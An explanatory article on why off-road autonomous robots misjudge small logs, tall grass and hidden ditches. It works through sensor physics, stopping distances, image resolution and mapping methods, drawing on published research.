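# Why Robots Still Misjudge Small and Ambiguous Objects in Rough Outdoor Terrain

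## What an off-road robot must see and how it sees it

Off-road autonomous driving means moving a vehicle without a human driver over ground that has no proper road, such as pasture, forest, desert or a construction site. *Autonomous Driving in Unstructured Environments* (Min, Si and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 250 papers, lists farming, mining, rescue and military work among the uses. The vehicle has to work out from its own sensors where the ground is, what stands on it and where it falls away, early enough to brake or steer. Engineers call this perception.

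A wheeled robot crossing a meadow at 6 m/s, roughly the speed of a cyclist, might come to a ditch half a metre deep. Beyond the ditch, a patch of grass taller than the robot's bumper might hide all but the upper edge of a fallen trunk. The ditch is a negative obstacle, where the ground falls away, and the trunk is a positive obstacle, which rises above the ground. The grass may not be an obstacle. If the robot mistakes the ditch for level ground, its front wheels drop in and it can't continue. If it mistakes the trunk for more grass, it hits the trunk. The opposite mistakes seem less serious. A robot that treats the grass as a solid obstacle makes a long detour, or finds no way round and stops until a person takes over.

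Walking robots have the same problems. DSIAC's *Perception and Navigation Algorithms for Legged Robots*, an article from a US defence information centre, uses "freezing" to mean that the planner finds no feasible path and halts the robot. It also describes collision and entrapment, in which vegetation holds the legs while the planner still commands motion. Errors are more serious at higher speeds. In *AlphaTruck*, Rana, Thorpe and colleagues (2026) drive a one-fifth-scale truck off-road at 6 to 10 m/s, and they point out that a mapping mistake that would only force a slow robot to take a detour makes a fast one crash.

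### Cameras, stereo, lidar and radar

A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction. It distinguishes green stems from grey stone well and uses little power. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of about 2 W for a camera and 20 W for a typical lidar. But a single picture doesn't directly measure distance.

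Two cameras side by side can measure distance. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, the disparity $d$, in pixels. With a focal length $f$ in pixels and a gap $B$ between the cameras, the distance is $Z = fB/d$. For example, with $f = 700$ and $B = 0.12$ m, a point 10 m away shifts by 8.4 pixels and a point 30 m away by only 2.8. If the measured shift is half a pixel too small, the near point is placed at 10.6 m, which is a tolerable error, but the far point is placed at 36.5 m, which is too far off. Matching also needs texture. Marsal and colleagues list smooth surfaces, small details, glare and shadow among the causes of stereo failure.

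Lidar measures distance by firing short pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. A pulse takes about 133 nanoseconds to reach an object 20 m away and return. Pulses sent in many directions produce a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points, by day or night. One pulse can return several echoes, because part of the light strikes a grass blade or a dust grain and the rest travels on to whatever lies behind. In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) fitted lidars to a large dump truck and compared a setting that keeps the strongest echo with one that keeps the last. In heavy dust, the strongest echo came from the dust, while the last echo preserved the ground and the objects behind the cloud. DSIAC describes maps that add up echo strength in each cell to tell solid trunks from loose grass, but cautions that they may miss a barbed-wire fence.

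Radar times echoes of radio waves. It can work in fog or dust that blocks light, but its picture is coarse. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) cites radar detecting vehicles at up to 180 m, but warns that it may miss objects that contain no metal, depending on how moist they are. That is a drawback for a robot that must detect logs. Rana and colleagues list one lidar and one depth camera on their small truck, and no radar. The full-size off-road vehicle in *Uncertainty-aware Accurate Elevation Modeling for Off-road Navigation via Neural Processes* (2025), which can reach 20 m/s, carries three 32-beam lidars and four stereo cameras.

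### From one image and one scan to a path

Suppose the robot in the meadow takes a picture and a lidar scan at the same instant. A neural network for semantic segmentation assigns a class such as grass, log or water to every pixel in the picture. Because these labels only have positions in the image, the software uses measured depth to project them onto a grid of the ground seen from above. On AlphaTruck, an off-the-shelf network called ClipSeg segments images 24 times a second, and the depth camera measures distance.

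A lidar scan is already a point cloud, and the first job is to decide which points are ground. Marsal and colleagues, whose open-source software covers every step from sensor to wheel command, do this with a cloth simulation. The program turns the point cloud upside down and drops a stiff virtual cloth onto it. Objects that stood on the ground are now hollows, which the cloth spans, and its resting shape is the estimate of the ground. Each point's height above ground is its distance from the cloth.

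The right stiffness for the cloth depends on the terrain, and every method of this kind has some setting that must be matched to the terrain. Otsuki and colleagues encountered this problem with the ground filter in Autoware, an open-source driving system designed mainly for public roads. The filter sorts points by slope and height, and it labeled bumpy ground as obstacles with one choice of thresholds and small rocks as ground with another. A newer filter classified the uneven terrain as ground and still picked out a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation, though the comparison they show covers a single site.

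The elevation map comes next. It is a grid seen from above in which each cell normally stores the height of the ground, though Marsal and colleagues instead store the height of the obstacle above the cloth. Cells keep their contents when an obstacle leaves the field of view, so a rock stays on the map after the robot turns away. Much of such a map is empty or provisional at any moment. *Uncertainty-aware Accurate Elevation Modeling for Off-road Navigation via Neural Processes* gets reference heights for testing by combining 300 lidar scans and taking the lowest point in each cell. The scans run from 15 seconds before the moment in question to 15 seconds after it, and a moving robot has only the earlier half.

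The software then turns heights into a costmap, a grid in which each cell stores how undesirable it is to drive there. Marsal and colleagues block any cell containing something taller than 30 cm and leave every other cell free. Their program widens the blocked areas by the size of the robot, and a search algorithm called A* finds the least undesirable route through the remaining cells. A local planner then turns the route into speed and steering commands. AlphaTruck's planner instead simulates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle over the next two seconds, which is 20 m of ground at 10 m/s. It scores them against the terrain map and repeats the process up to 50 times a second.

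Under the 30 cm rule, the meadow's 80 cm grass counts as an obstacle, but a trunk whose top is 25 cm above the ground does not. The ditch does not rise above the ground, so a height threshold alone does not mark it. In simulation, with the settings meant for the real robot, the lidar version of this software reached its goal in 24 of 30 runs on flat ground with cubes as obstacles and in 22 of 30 among trees and rocks. It succeeded in only 12 of 30 after Marsal and colleagues added uneven ground and tall grass that the robot could have driven through. Because they added both at once, these runs cannot be used to determine how much of the drop was due to the grass. On three real outdoor courses, where the team had placed the obstacles, all nine lidar runs succeeded.

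The camera's labels should fix some of this, but only if they are right. If the grid marks the tall cells as grass, the planner can give them a low penalty, and if it marks the low trunk as a log, the planner can give it a high one.

### How a network learns its classes

A segmentation network is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. People label each pixel in the training images with its class. The network predicts a class for each pixel, a second formula measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights capture whatever patterns of colour, texture and shape separated the classes in those images.

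For each pixel the finished network computes one score $z_k$ for every class $k$ on its list and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A robot whose list of classes is grass, log, rock and soil might come upon a roll of rusty fencing, which was in none of the training images. If the network gives the four classes scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, the probabilities are 61% grass, 22% log, 9% rock and 8% soil. They always add up to 100% because the formula has no option for "none of these". They also don't show whether the object is a poor match for every class, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave them unchanged. Adding a class called "other" helps a little, but the network has to learn that class from examples too, and no one can collect examples of everything.

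A segmentation network labels every pixel, whereas an object detector draws boxes around objects and can return no box for something it doesn't recognize. If that object is a boulder, missing it is still dangerous. Otsuki and colleagues note that the standard lidar detector in Autoware has five classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Newer networks such as ClipSeg accept class names as typed text, so an engineer can change the list without retraining, but someone still has to think of the right words before the drive.

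### What the object is, and whether the vehicle can cross it

An off-road robot must judge traversability, meaning whether, and at what speed and risk, a particular vehicle can cross a patch of ground. Identifying an object correctly is not enough to judge this, because one vehicle may be able to cross an object that another cannot. Guastella and Muscato (2020), in *Learning-Based Methods of Perception and Navigation for Ground Vehicles in Unstructured Environments*, distinguish traversability from obstacle avoidance because most of the time nothing blocks the vehicle and it is choosing between better and worse routes.

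Whether an object is an obstacle depends on the robot. A root 6 cm high stops MuSHR, a small research car with 3 cm of ground clearance, but AlphaTruck, with almost 11 cm, can drive over it. One of the methods that DSIAC describes for the four-legged robot Spot groups bushes with trees as vegetation to avoid, while the 1.5-tonne army test vehicles that the National Research Council reviewed pushed through brush and even small trees. Even if a network correctly identifies a bush, the robot still has to determine whether it can drive through it. Shape matters as well as size. Otsuki and colleagues observe that a truck may be able to cross a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high, and that what it can cross may also change with its load.

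Guastella and Muscato describe two main ways to turn perception into a driving cost. Terrain classification assigns classes that matter for navigation, and a later step converts them into costs. Regression trains a model to output the cost directly as a continuous number, for instance from the vibration or power use the vehicle has recorded on similar ground. The classes used in terrain classification need not be names of objects. Another system in the DSIAC article sorts pixels into stable, granular, poor-foothold and high-resistance terrain, which are classes suited to a legged robot, but the list is still fixed.

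### Why roads are easier

In 1995 RALPH, a Carnegie Mellon University steering system that used a single video camera, kept a van in its lane for 2,796 of 2,850 miles, according to the National Research Council. A human controlled the speed, changed lanes and dealt with other traffic. RALPH could steer by any feature parallel to the road, such as painted lines, the pavement edge, wear marks or a trail of oil drops, so road builders had in effect solved much of the perception problem in advance.

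Open ground has no such features. On public roads, a car can also compare what it senses with a detailed map made beforehand, and most of the objects it must recognise belong to a few recurring types. Min and colleagues explain why both of these help less off-road. Seasons and weather alter natural terrain, so maps quickly go out of date, and nobody can drive through a disaster area beforehand to map it. Natural objects blend into each other without clear borders, and two members of the same class may look nothing alike. There is also less training data, as the off-road datasets in their survey are small compared with the urban ones.

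Mike McGinty, who heads DCE, a British company that makes and sells robotic vehicles, told Business Insider that a line on the ground might be a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow, a crocodile or a person, according to the Indonesian news report *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan* (2026). He expects another company to solve the problem of telling these apart.

### The same hazards in 2002

The National Research Council's study for the US Army identified these hazards over twenty years ago. It gave ditches as its example of a negative obstacle, and listed rocks and stumps hidden in grass and "fallen trees masked by grass" among the things a robot would have to cope with. Much of its evidence came from Demo III, an army programme that ran from 1998 to 2002, and several of the failures there could have happened in the meadow described above.

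In trials in September 1999, the vehicles identified obstacles by geometry alone and steered around clumps of high grass. A year later, at Fort Knox, they mistook the tops of tall grass for the ground. Where the grass ended, the ground appeared to drop, so the vehicles avoided clear, open terrain. At a demonstration that members of the council's committee watched in November 2001, the lidar detected dust clouds as walls, and operators had to intervene to get the vehicles moving again. The vehicles did push through brush that day, but only because people already knew that nothing was hidden in it. The council found no proven method of detecting hidden obstacles.

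Some of its suggestions have since become practice, such as using the last lidar pulse to deal with dust, the setting Otsuki and colleagues prefer in 2026. Computing has changed more. In 2002 the texture analysis that sorted soil from bushes and grass was too slow to run during a drive, so researchers applied it afterwards to recorded data. AlphaTruck, a vehicle of 11 to 13 kg that costs about $9,000, runs segmentation, mapping and planning together on one embedded computer. Larger programmes also continue, including RACER, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Sakell photographed it in Texas in October 2025 (*RACER*, 2026).

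The council also set out requirements for cross-country perception that apply to any sensor or algorithm: the size of the obstacles the vehicle must avoid at a given speed, and the distance at which it must detect them to stop or turn.

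## How small an object must be detected, and how far ahead

The distance depends mainly on how quickly the vehicle can stop. After an object comes into view, the vehicle keeps its speed $v$ for a reaction time $t$ while the software and brakes respond, and then slows with a deceleration $a$. Its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 3 m/s², a vehicle needs 6.7 m to stop from 5 m/s and 21.7 m from 10 m/s. The robot in the meadow, travelling at 6 m/s, needs 9 m. Doubling the speed from 5 to 10 m/s more than triples the stopping distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

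Urmson (2005), in a Carnegie Mellon thesis on fast off-road driving, also takes about 0.5 s as a typical reaction time but assumes better grip, which allows braking at about 4.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, that would shorten the stopping distance to 15.2 m. Grip can also be worse. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), on road cars, notes that a change in the weather can alter the stopping distance significantly. On a 10° descent, gravity cancels about 1.7 of the 3 m/s² of braking deceleration, which roughly doubles the stopping distance from 10 m/s.

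Waiting for a map update can also use up half a second. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that searches outdoor sites for litter and other objects and updates its map twice a second. If an object appears just after one update, the next comes half a second later. In that time the robot travels about 20 cm at its average speed of 0.43 m/s, but at 10 m/s it would travel 5 m. Rana and colleagues put AlphaTruck's limit at about 10 m/s, partly because its sensing range leaves too little time to react at higher speeds.

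These distances are the minimum for an emergency stop. A robot moving at 10 m/s covers 21.7 m in about two seconds, whereas *AevaScenes* (2026), a lidar dataset for long-range driving, calls for about 15 seconds of warning at 60 mph.

A vehicle needs less distance to swerve than to stop. Urmson calculates that a stereo camera with a useful range of 17.7 m allows a speed of about 11 m/s if the vehicle must be able to stop, and about 16 m/s if it can always swerve. The higher speed applies only if no obstacle forces the vehicle more than 2 m sideways. A long trunk across the path would force it farther, and Urmson considers it unsafe to rely only on swerving without some prior knowledge of the terrain.

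How small an object a vehicle must detect depends on what it can drive over. Kelly (1994), in *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation Problem*, argues that a fast vehicle can guarantee its safety only if it can resolve the smallest obstacle that could harm it. A log 15 cm high is such an obstacle for AlphaTruck, which has almost 11 cm of ground clearance.

### Pixels and beams on a 15 cm log

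A camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 90° horizontal field of view has a focal length $f$ of 640 pixels. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ is $fH/Z$ pixels tall in the image, so the log is about 14 pixels tall at 6.7 m and 4 pixels tall at 21.7 m.

The number of lidar beams that hit the log depends on the beam spacing and the distance. Beams 0.35° apart vertically are 4 cm apart at 6.7 m, where three or four of them hit the log, and 13 cm apart at 21.7 m, where usually only one does. If the beams were 2° apart, the gaps at 21.7 m would be about 76 cm, and the log would usually lie between two beams.

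| Speed | Stopping distance | Camera pixels on the log (height) | Lidar beams on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3.0 m | 32 | about 8 |
| 5 m/s | 6.7 m | 14 | 3 or 4 |
| 6 m/s | 9.0 m | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| 10 m/s | 21.7 m | 4 | usually 1 |

The log's orientation also affects how many pixels it covers. If it is 2 m long and lies across the path, it appears 59 pixels wide and 4 high at 21.7 m. If it points towards the robot, it appears about 4 pixels across and is hard to tell from a clod of earth. Hines, Stepanas and colleagues (2020) note in *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* that ditches cover even fewer pixels.

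### How the software loses the log

Many networks take small images to save time. Shrinking the 1,280-pixel-wide picture to 224 pixels wide, with its proportions unchanged, divides every length by 5.7, so the log at 21.7 m becomes 0.8 pixels high. Its colour blends with the grass above and below it, and no later stage of the network can separate them.

The network then groups the pixels. *MANTLE* (2026), a system for finding boulders in Mars rover images, uses DINOv2, a vision foundation model that cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into one list of numbers. If the original image is shrunk to 224 pixels wide, each patch covers 80 by 80 of the original pixels, an area 2.7 m across at a distance of 21.7 m. The log fills at most about one eighteenth of that area. A network can learn to preserve fine lines within a patch, but most of this patch shows grass.

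Other networks use pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum. After the resolution has been halved five times, each value covers an area 32 pixels wide. Even if the picture isn't shrunk beforehand, the log fills only about an eighth of that area's height. Lidar software can lose small objects in the same way. *Omni-Perception* (2025), which covers collision avoidance for legged robots, reports that averaging distant points destroyed the features of very small objects, such as a thin rod.

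The map can also hide a small object. In a map cell 40 cm wide, a log 15 cm thick covers a little over a third of the area. If the cell stores average height, the log raises it by only about 5 cm, and by less if the log straddles two cells. Storing the highest point instead preserves the full 15 cm, but then one noisy point or a blade of grass raises the cell just as much.

Smaller cells would help, but covering the same area with 10 cm cells instead of 40 cm cells takes 16 times as many. *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (Palladin, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the memory and computing needed for top-down maps also grow with the square of the range. Hines and colleagues used 10 cm cells but kept their map to about 10 m by 10 m around the robot, because position errors distort a larger one. Such a map reaches about 5 m ahead, which is less than the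 stopping distance from 5 m/s.

### Noise, blur and vibration

Thakker, Alatur and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sent robots through mines and a power plant, and reported that obstacles about as large as the depth sensors' noise were hard to detect. They suggested more ground clearance as one solution (*Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions*, 2020).

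Their software also reduced detail with distance. A map reaching 10 m used only the latest depth measurements and kept fine detail. A map reaching 50 m merged several scans and ignored rocks smaller than 30 cm, because errors in the robot's estimated position made smaller features unreliable. The robots averaged less than 1 m/s, so they could stop well within the detailed map. With the braking figures above, a vehicle travelling faster than about 6.4 m/s would need more than 10 m to stop, so it would have to rely on the 50 m map, which would leave out a 15 cm log.

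With a stereo camera, misjudging the disparity by $\Delta d$ pixels causes an error in distance of approximately

$$\Delta Z = \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\Delta d$$

For two of the example cameras mounted 12 cm apart, an error of half a pixel changes the measured distance to a point by about 0.3 m at 6.7 m and by 3 m at 21.7 m. An error in distance also changes the measured height, because the camera looks slightly downwards at the log. If the camera is 1 m above the ground and places the top of the log 3 m too far away, it also places it about 12 cm too low, so the log appears to be 3 cm high.

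Newer short-range results are better, but they vary by surface. *MARE* (2026), a simulator for lunar rovers, tested stereo depth up to 6 m away. Where the software found a match, the median error was below 5 mm on the ground, but on rocks it is known only to be below 10 cm. The software found a valid depth for 99.5% of sunlit rock pixels and 87.6% of shadowed ones.

Lidar doesn't have this quadratic error in distance, but it is sensitive to errors in where it points. Urmson calculates that for a lidar 2 m above flat ground, a tilt error of 0.1° moves the spot where the beam lands by about 40 cm at 21.7 m, which can leave a gap between scans wide enough to miss the log. Vibration causes such pointing errors in any sensor. On the robot that Kafkasyali and colleagues tested, walking shook the camera mount by 0.68° on average, and careful tuning reduced this to 0.22°. At 21.7 m, those angles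 shift the camera's aim by 26 cm and 8 cm, measured across the line of sight.

Motion also blurs the image. If the vehicle pitches at 30° per second, the picture moves by 3 pixels during a camera exposure of a hundredth of a second. That is most of the log's height in the image at 21.7 m. Lidar has a similar problem, since a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 1 m during a tenth-of-a-second scan. Software can correct for this movement, but Rana and colleagues still name smearing as the other reason for AlphaTruck's speed limit.

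### Measured detection ranges

Calculations of this kind can predict real performance well when the target is simple. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculates that an orchard robot's lidar should reliably detect a 5 cm wide reflective strip, like those on safety vests, out to 3.6 m. In tests, the detection rate dropped beyond roughly that distance. The robot needed at most 1.4 m to stop, so this range was sufficient.

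Kafkasyali and colleagues measured how often a camera-based detector found objects at different distances outdoors. The detector found trash cans in over 90% of frames out to 6 m, but it rarely found bottles or orange number plates beyond 3.5 m. Even at the best distance, it found bottles in only 52% of frames and plates in 25%.

The plates were larger than the bottles, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Kafkasyali and colleagues' figures imply a focal length of about 361 pixels, so a 40 cm wide plate still spans about 41 pixels at 3.5 m. They suggest that the background, lighting or the detector's training data may be responsible, but their data do not distinguish between them. If a detector can miss a bright orange plate at 41 pixels, 14 pixels seem too few to detect a brown log in brown grass, although a detector trained specifically on logs might do better.

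Two other measurements show the same decline with distance. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) reports that most of a lidar's failures to detect the cones around blast holes in a simulated mine occurred between 3 and 6 m, and that failures were rare within 3 m. *Safe and Fuel-Efficient Motion Planning for Lunar Propulsive Drones* (2026) reports that a lunar drone correctly identified less than 85% of rock pixels from heights above about 60 m. The drone has a good chance of finding a missed rock as it descends and can still divert. A ground vehicle also gets a better view as it approaches, but by then it may be too close to stop.

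None of these studies measured how well a vehicle driving off-road at 5 to 10 m/s detects logs or rocks. The closest is *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024), which studied how to predict a fast vehicle's motion from the terrain ahead but did not test obstacle detection. It found that terrain features became unreliable at greater distances because lidar points were sparse and some ground was hidden.

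### What each remedy costs

A camera with three times as many pixels across the same view puts 13 pixels on the log at 21.7 m instead of 4. It also produces nine times as much data, and the benefit disappears if the software shrinks the picture again. Even the original 1,280-pixel picture, processed at full size, gives a patch-based network about 33 times as many patches as the 224-pixel version. Standard networks of this type compare every patch with every other, so that part of the work grows about a thousandfold. Kelly showed in 1994 that the computing needed for guaranteed safety grows as a power of the product of speed and reaction time. An engineer who wants the robot to drive faster with the same computer must give up resolution or reliability.

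Image tiling cuts a picture into pieces and processes each at full resolution. A picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels needs 24 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. A computer that processes 24 tiles a second takes one second per picture, and a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 10 m in that time. Tiling can also split an object across tiles and remove surroundings that might help to identify it.

Processing only the part of the picture that matters takes less computation. Kelly proposed this for depth images, having estimated that up to 98% of the data from the sensors of the time was redundant. With a camera 1 m above flat ground, the ground between 15 and 30 m away falls within a band 21 pixels high. But rough ground tilts the vehicle, and a tilt of 3° moves the band by 34 pixels. A band 100 pixels high would allow for this and contain only 14% of the picture, though a hill or dip ahead could put the relevant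 ground outside it.

A narrow-angle camera concentrates its pixels on the ground ahead. With a 30° view, the same 1,280 pixels put about 17 on the log at 21.7 m, but the camera covers a strip less than 12 m wide at that distance, compared with 43 m for the 90° view, so it may miss what lies round a bend. It also magnifies motion blur as much as the log, so it doesn't help if blur is the main problem. A moving mount can point the camera into the bend, but when Kafkasyali and colleagues used one, fast panning produced false obstacles around their robot, and the robot detected fewer objects in the runs with the mount switched on. They consider the comparison inconclusive because the runs also differed in other ways.

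Merging frames over time gives the detector several chances to find an object. If it finds an object in 52% of frames and its failures are independent, it misses the object in all five of five frames only 2.5% of the time. In practice, successive frames share glare and background, so the failures are not independent. For this reason, Kafkasyali and colleagues limit how much evidence their map can accumulate. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) reports that merging also reduces false alarms from cracks and spots about as large in the image as real obstacles, but warns that such filtering will affect the detection of real objects.

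The robot also keeps moving while it waits for the frames. *AevaScenes* calculates that a vehicle at 60 mph travels about 13 m in five frames, or half a second. At 10 m/s, the robot travels 5 m in that time, so it must first detect the log at 26.7 m instead of 21.7 m. At 26.7 m, the log covers fewer than 4 pixels.

Driving slower shortens the stopping distance, so the vehicle can detect the log from closer, where it covers more pixels, without new hardware. Kafkasyali and colleagues built a map that counts a view with no detections as evidence of clear ground only if an object of the chosen size would cover more than 18 pixels. In the example camera's image, the log covers 18 pixels at 5.3 m, which limits the vehicle to about 4.4 m/s. At that speed a kilometre takes almost four minutes, compared with 100 seconds at 10 m/s. The limit may still be too high, because for objects as wide as the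 number plates, the map gave some weight to views with no detections out to 6 m, although the detector rarely found the plates beyond 3.5 m.

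## Detecting ditches and drops

From a distance, the near edge of a ditch hides almost all of the inside, and the visible part appears to shrink faster with distance than a log does.

Suppose a sensor at height $H$ looks across flat ground at a ditch of width $w$, with the near edge at distance $R$. The line of sight that just clears the near edge points down at an angle of about $H/R$ radians, and the line to the far edge points down at about $H/(R+w)$. The ditch fills the angle between them:

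$$\theta \approx \frac{H}{R} - \frac{H}{R+w} = \frac{Hw}{R(R+w)}$$

For a sensor at height $H$ and a ditch of width $w$ whose near edge is a distance $R$ away, the line of sight over that edge drops a further $Hw/R$ before it reaches the far wall. The robot therefore sees only the top $Hw/R$ of that wall.

With the sensor 1.5 m above the ground, a ditch 1 m wide is about 9 pixels high in the example camera's image at 10 m and 2 pixels at 20 m. Over the same range, the 15 cm log shrinks only from about 10 pixels to 5. Closer than about 9 m, the ditch covers more pixels than the log, so a slow robot has a fair chance of noticing it. A robot moving at 10 m/s needs 21.7 m to stop, and at that distance the ditch is only 2 pixels high.

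The robot can also learn little about depth from those pixels. From 10 m, it sees only the top 15 cm of the far wall, so a ditch 20 cm deep looks the same as one 2 m deep. If the ditch is 1 m deep, the robot can't see its floor until it is 1.5 m away. With the braking figures used earlier, a vehicle can stop in that distance only if it is moving at about 1.8 m/s or less and the sensor is right at the front. Raising the sensor to 3 m would double both the angle and the visible part of the wall, but a tall mast sways and catches branches.

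### Searching for gaps in lidar returns

On level ground, lidar beams land in rows. With beams 0.35° apart and a sensor 1.5 m up, the rows are about 40 cm apart at 10 m. If there is a ditch 1 m wide at that distance, the beams that would have hit level ground there carry on to the ditch's far wall, leaving a 1 m strip with no points. A program can flag any strip wider than the expected spacing. But the spacing grows with the square of the distance. At 20 m the rows are about 1.6 m apart, so the ditch can fall between two of them and go undetected. The method also assumes nearly level ground, because a gentle dip or the far side of a small rise widens the spacing too.

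Hines and colleagues describe several earlier refinements. Some programs trace each beam to find the places it could not reach, then use the measured ground nearby to decide whether each is an obstacle. Another trains a classifier on the points below the beam's path. All of them infer a ditch from its surroundings, because the lidar has measured little or nothing inside it.

Where the lidar does reach the floor, as in a pothole or a shallow rut, a program can measure how far the points lie below the surrounding surface. *LOGOS* (Ming, Qian and colleagues, 2026) slides a window across the scan and fits a small flat patch to the points in each position. It discards patches that break the smoothness of the surface and blends the rest into one continuous ground surface. It then labels points far enough below that surface as negative obstacles and points far enough above it as positive ones. Because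 it skips any window with too few points, it cannot measure the depth of a distant ditch that returns no points from inside.

Ming and colleagues also explain why neural networks that classify each lidar point tend to label shallow potholes as ground. A pothole contains few points, its shape resembles the ordinary unevenness of the surface, and rare kinds of hole seldom appear in training data. Fitting a single plane or simple curve to the ground causes the opposite error, marking natural bumps as obstacles. They report that LOGOS clearly outperforms earlier methods on scans from city streets and mine haul roads. Both settings are roads, though, and a meadow may not have enough smooth surface for the fit.

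### Checking whether the robot has looked properly

A gap in the points may only mean that the lidar hasn't covered the area yet. *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes software that deals with this problem, written for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots explored tunnels, caves and underground buildings. The software finds map cells with no lidar returns and traces a line across the map from the robot to each one. It discards cells that lie behind an obstacle, a small step or an upward slope. If there were ground in the remaining cells, the lidar should have received an echo from them.

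That rule alone produced many false alarms. When a robot turned from a narrow passage into a room, the lidar had not yet swept the whole floor, and the program marked the unscanned parts as drops. Dixit and colleagues therefore added a coverage check. For each cell, the program averages the positions from which the robot has had a clear view of it. The cell can count as a negative obstacle only when the robot is at least a set distance from that average position.

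If the set distance is 1 m, a robot driving straight must travel about 2 m before a gap passes the check, because its average position lies halfway back along its path. A vehicle that needs 21.7 m to stop would then have to detect the gap at almost 24 m. If the robot stands still, the gap never passes the check, no matter how long the sensors observe it.

The program also treats distant gaps as less certain, because lidar points thin out with range, and it likewise relaxes its threshold for ground steps as distance increases. One of the team's robots has 10 cm of ground clearance, and Dixit and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10 cm step at 100 m would require an angular accuracy better than 0.06°. Relaxing the threshold prevents false alarms at long range, but it also means the program misses real steps until the robot is closer.

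On the final course, a staircase led down from a narrow corridor, which made the drop harder to detect, but the robots still planned safe paths. Dixit and colleagues illustrate their method with scenes like this one but do not give a detection rate for ditches, so it is hard to tell how many the coverage check detects late or misses.

### Limiting how high the unseen ground can be

Hines and colleagues' software, built for the same competition, works out the highest level the hidden ground could reach. It divides the space around the robot into 10 cm cubes and records whether each is occupied, free or unobserved. The program places a "virtual surface" wherever a beam has passed through a cube and nothing has measured the cube below. The real ground cannot be higher than this surface, or it would have stopped the beam. The virtual surface therefore represents the gentlest possible descent,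 and if even that is too steep, the robot must not go there.

The virtual surface slopes along the line of sight. For a sensor 1.5 m up, the slope is about 9° when the edge is 10 m away, 27° at 3 m and 45° at 1.5 m. If the vehicle can manage a 30° descent, the program can reject the drop as too steep only within 2.6 m of the edge. Farther away, the planner treats the unseen ground as passable, which brings the robot close enough to look.

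Hines and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules in simulation, using a trench the robot had to avoid and a hidden ramp it had to drive down to reach its goal. They ran each combination ten times.

| Treatment of unseen ground | Robot stays out of the trench | Robot finds the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Always impassable | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Always passable | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Virtual surface | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

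The simulation modeled neither the roughness of real terrain nor the vehicle's mechanics. On a real robot in a cave, the planner's first path led straight off a cliff. As the robot approached, the virtual surface steepened until the planner rejected it, and the robot backed up and went round.

This is risky because, as Hines and colleagues report, the costmap doesn't show the drop until seconds after the robot is in a position to judge it. With a delay of 2 s, a vehicle that must stop within 2.6 m can approach at no more than about 1.2 m/s. Slopes that steepen gradually also caused trouble, and in many tests the robot ended up on ground where it could not drive without sliding towards the drop. Hines and colleagues recommend approaching straight down the slope, so that the robot can reverse out, and stopping to wait for new measurements.

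### Using heat at night

Open ground cools at night by radiating heat to the cold sky. A trench wall faces the sky over only half its view and the opposite wall over the other half, so it loses heat about half as fast. For soil at 27 °C under a sky with an effective temperature of 12 °C, the loss is about 77 watts per square metre from open ground and 38 from the trench wall. Wind also cools open ground more than the inside of a trench. A thermal camera should therefore show the trench as a warm band.

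In trials in the early 2000s, a trench 53 cm wide stayed warmer than the soil around it from 9 pm to 6 am under a clear sky. A simple program that combined warmth with stereo depth detected it reliably at 6.1 m, whereas the predicted limit for stereo depth alone was about 4.2 m. With the braking figures used here, the extra distance raises the safe speed from about 3.7 to 4.7 m/s. The program also raised false alarms on warm wheel tracks. A foxhole wet from rain was no warmer than its surroundings at 10 pm, but it was warmer by 7 the next morning. During the day, sunlight can make the inside of a trench either warmer or cooler than its surroundings.

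Rankin, Huertas and Matthies (2007) extended the method by outlining candidate regions in the thermal image and keeping those that lay in the plane of the ground. They combined this thermal evidence with signs of a ditch in the stereo depth image and the terrain map. Warmth can indicate a possible deep hole even when the camera cannot see the floor. But the method still needs pixels on the far wall, and their number falls with distance, as in an ordinary image.

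Thermal cameras also appeal to armies because they work at night without emitting a signal. Rankin, Huertas and colleagues (2011), in *Unmanned ground vehicle perception using thermal infrared cameras*, note that a military vehicle sometimes has to avoid emitting strong signals that an enemy could detect. It then can't use lidar or radar, and an ordinary camera sees little in the dark.

### Predicting the ground that no sensor has seen

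A neural network can also predict the missing part of an elevation map from the part around it, which is called map completion. The network learns from other maps what usually lies beyond an edge. This could warn the robot of a hidden ditch before it reaches the edge, but only if the ditch resembles those in the training data.

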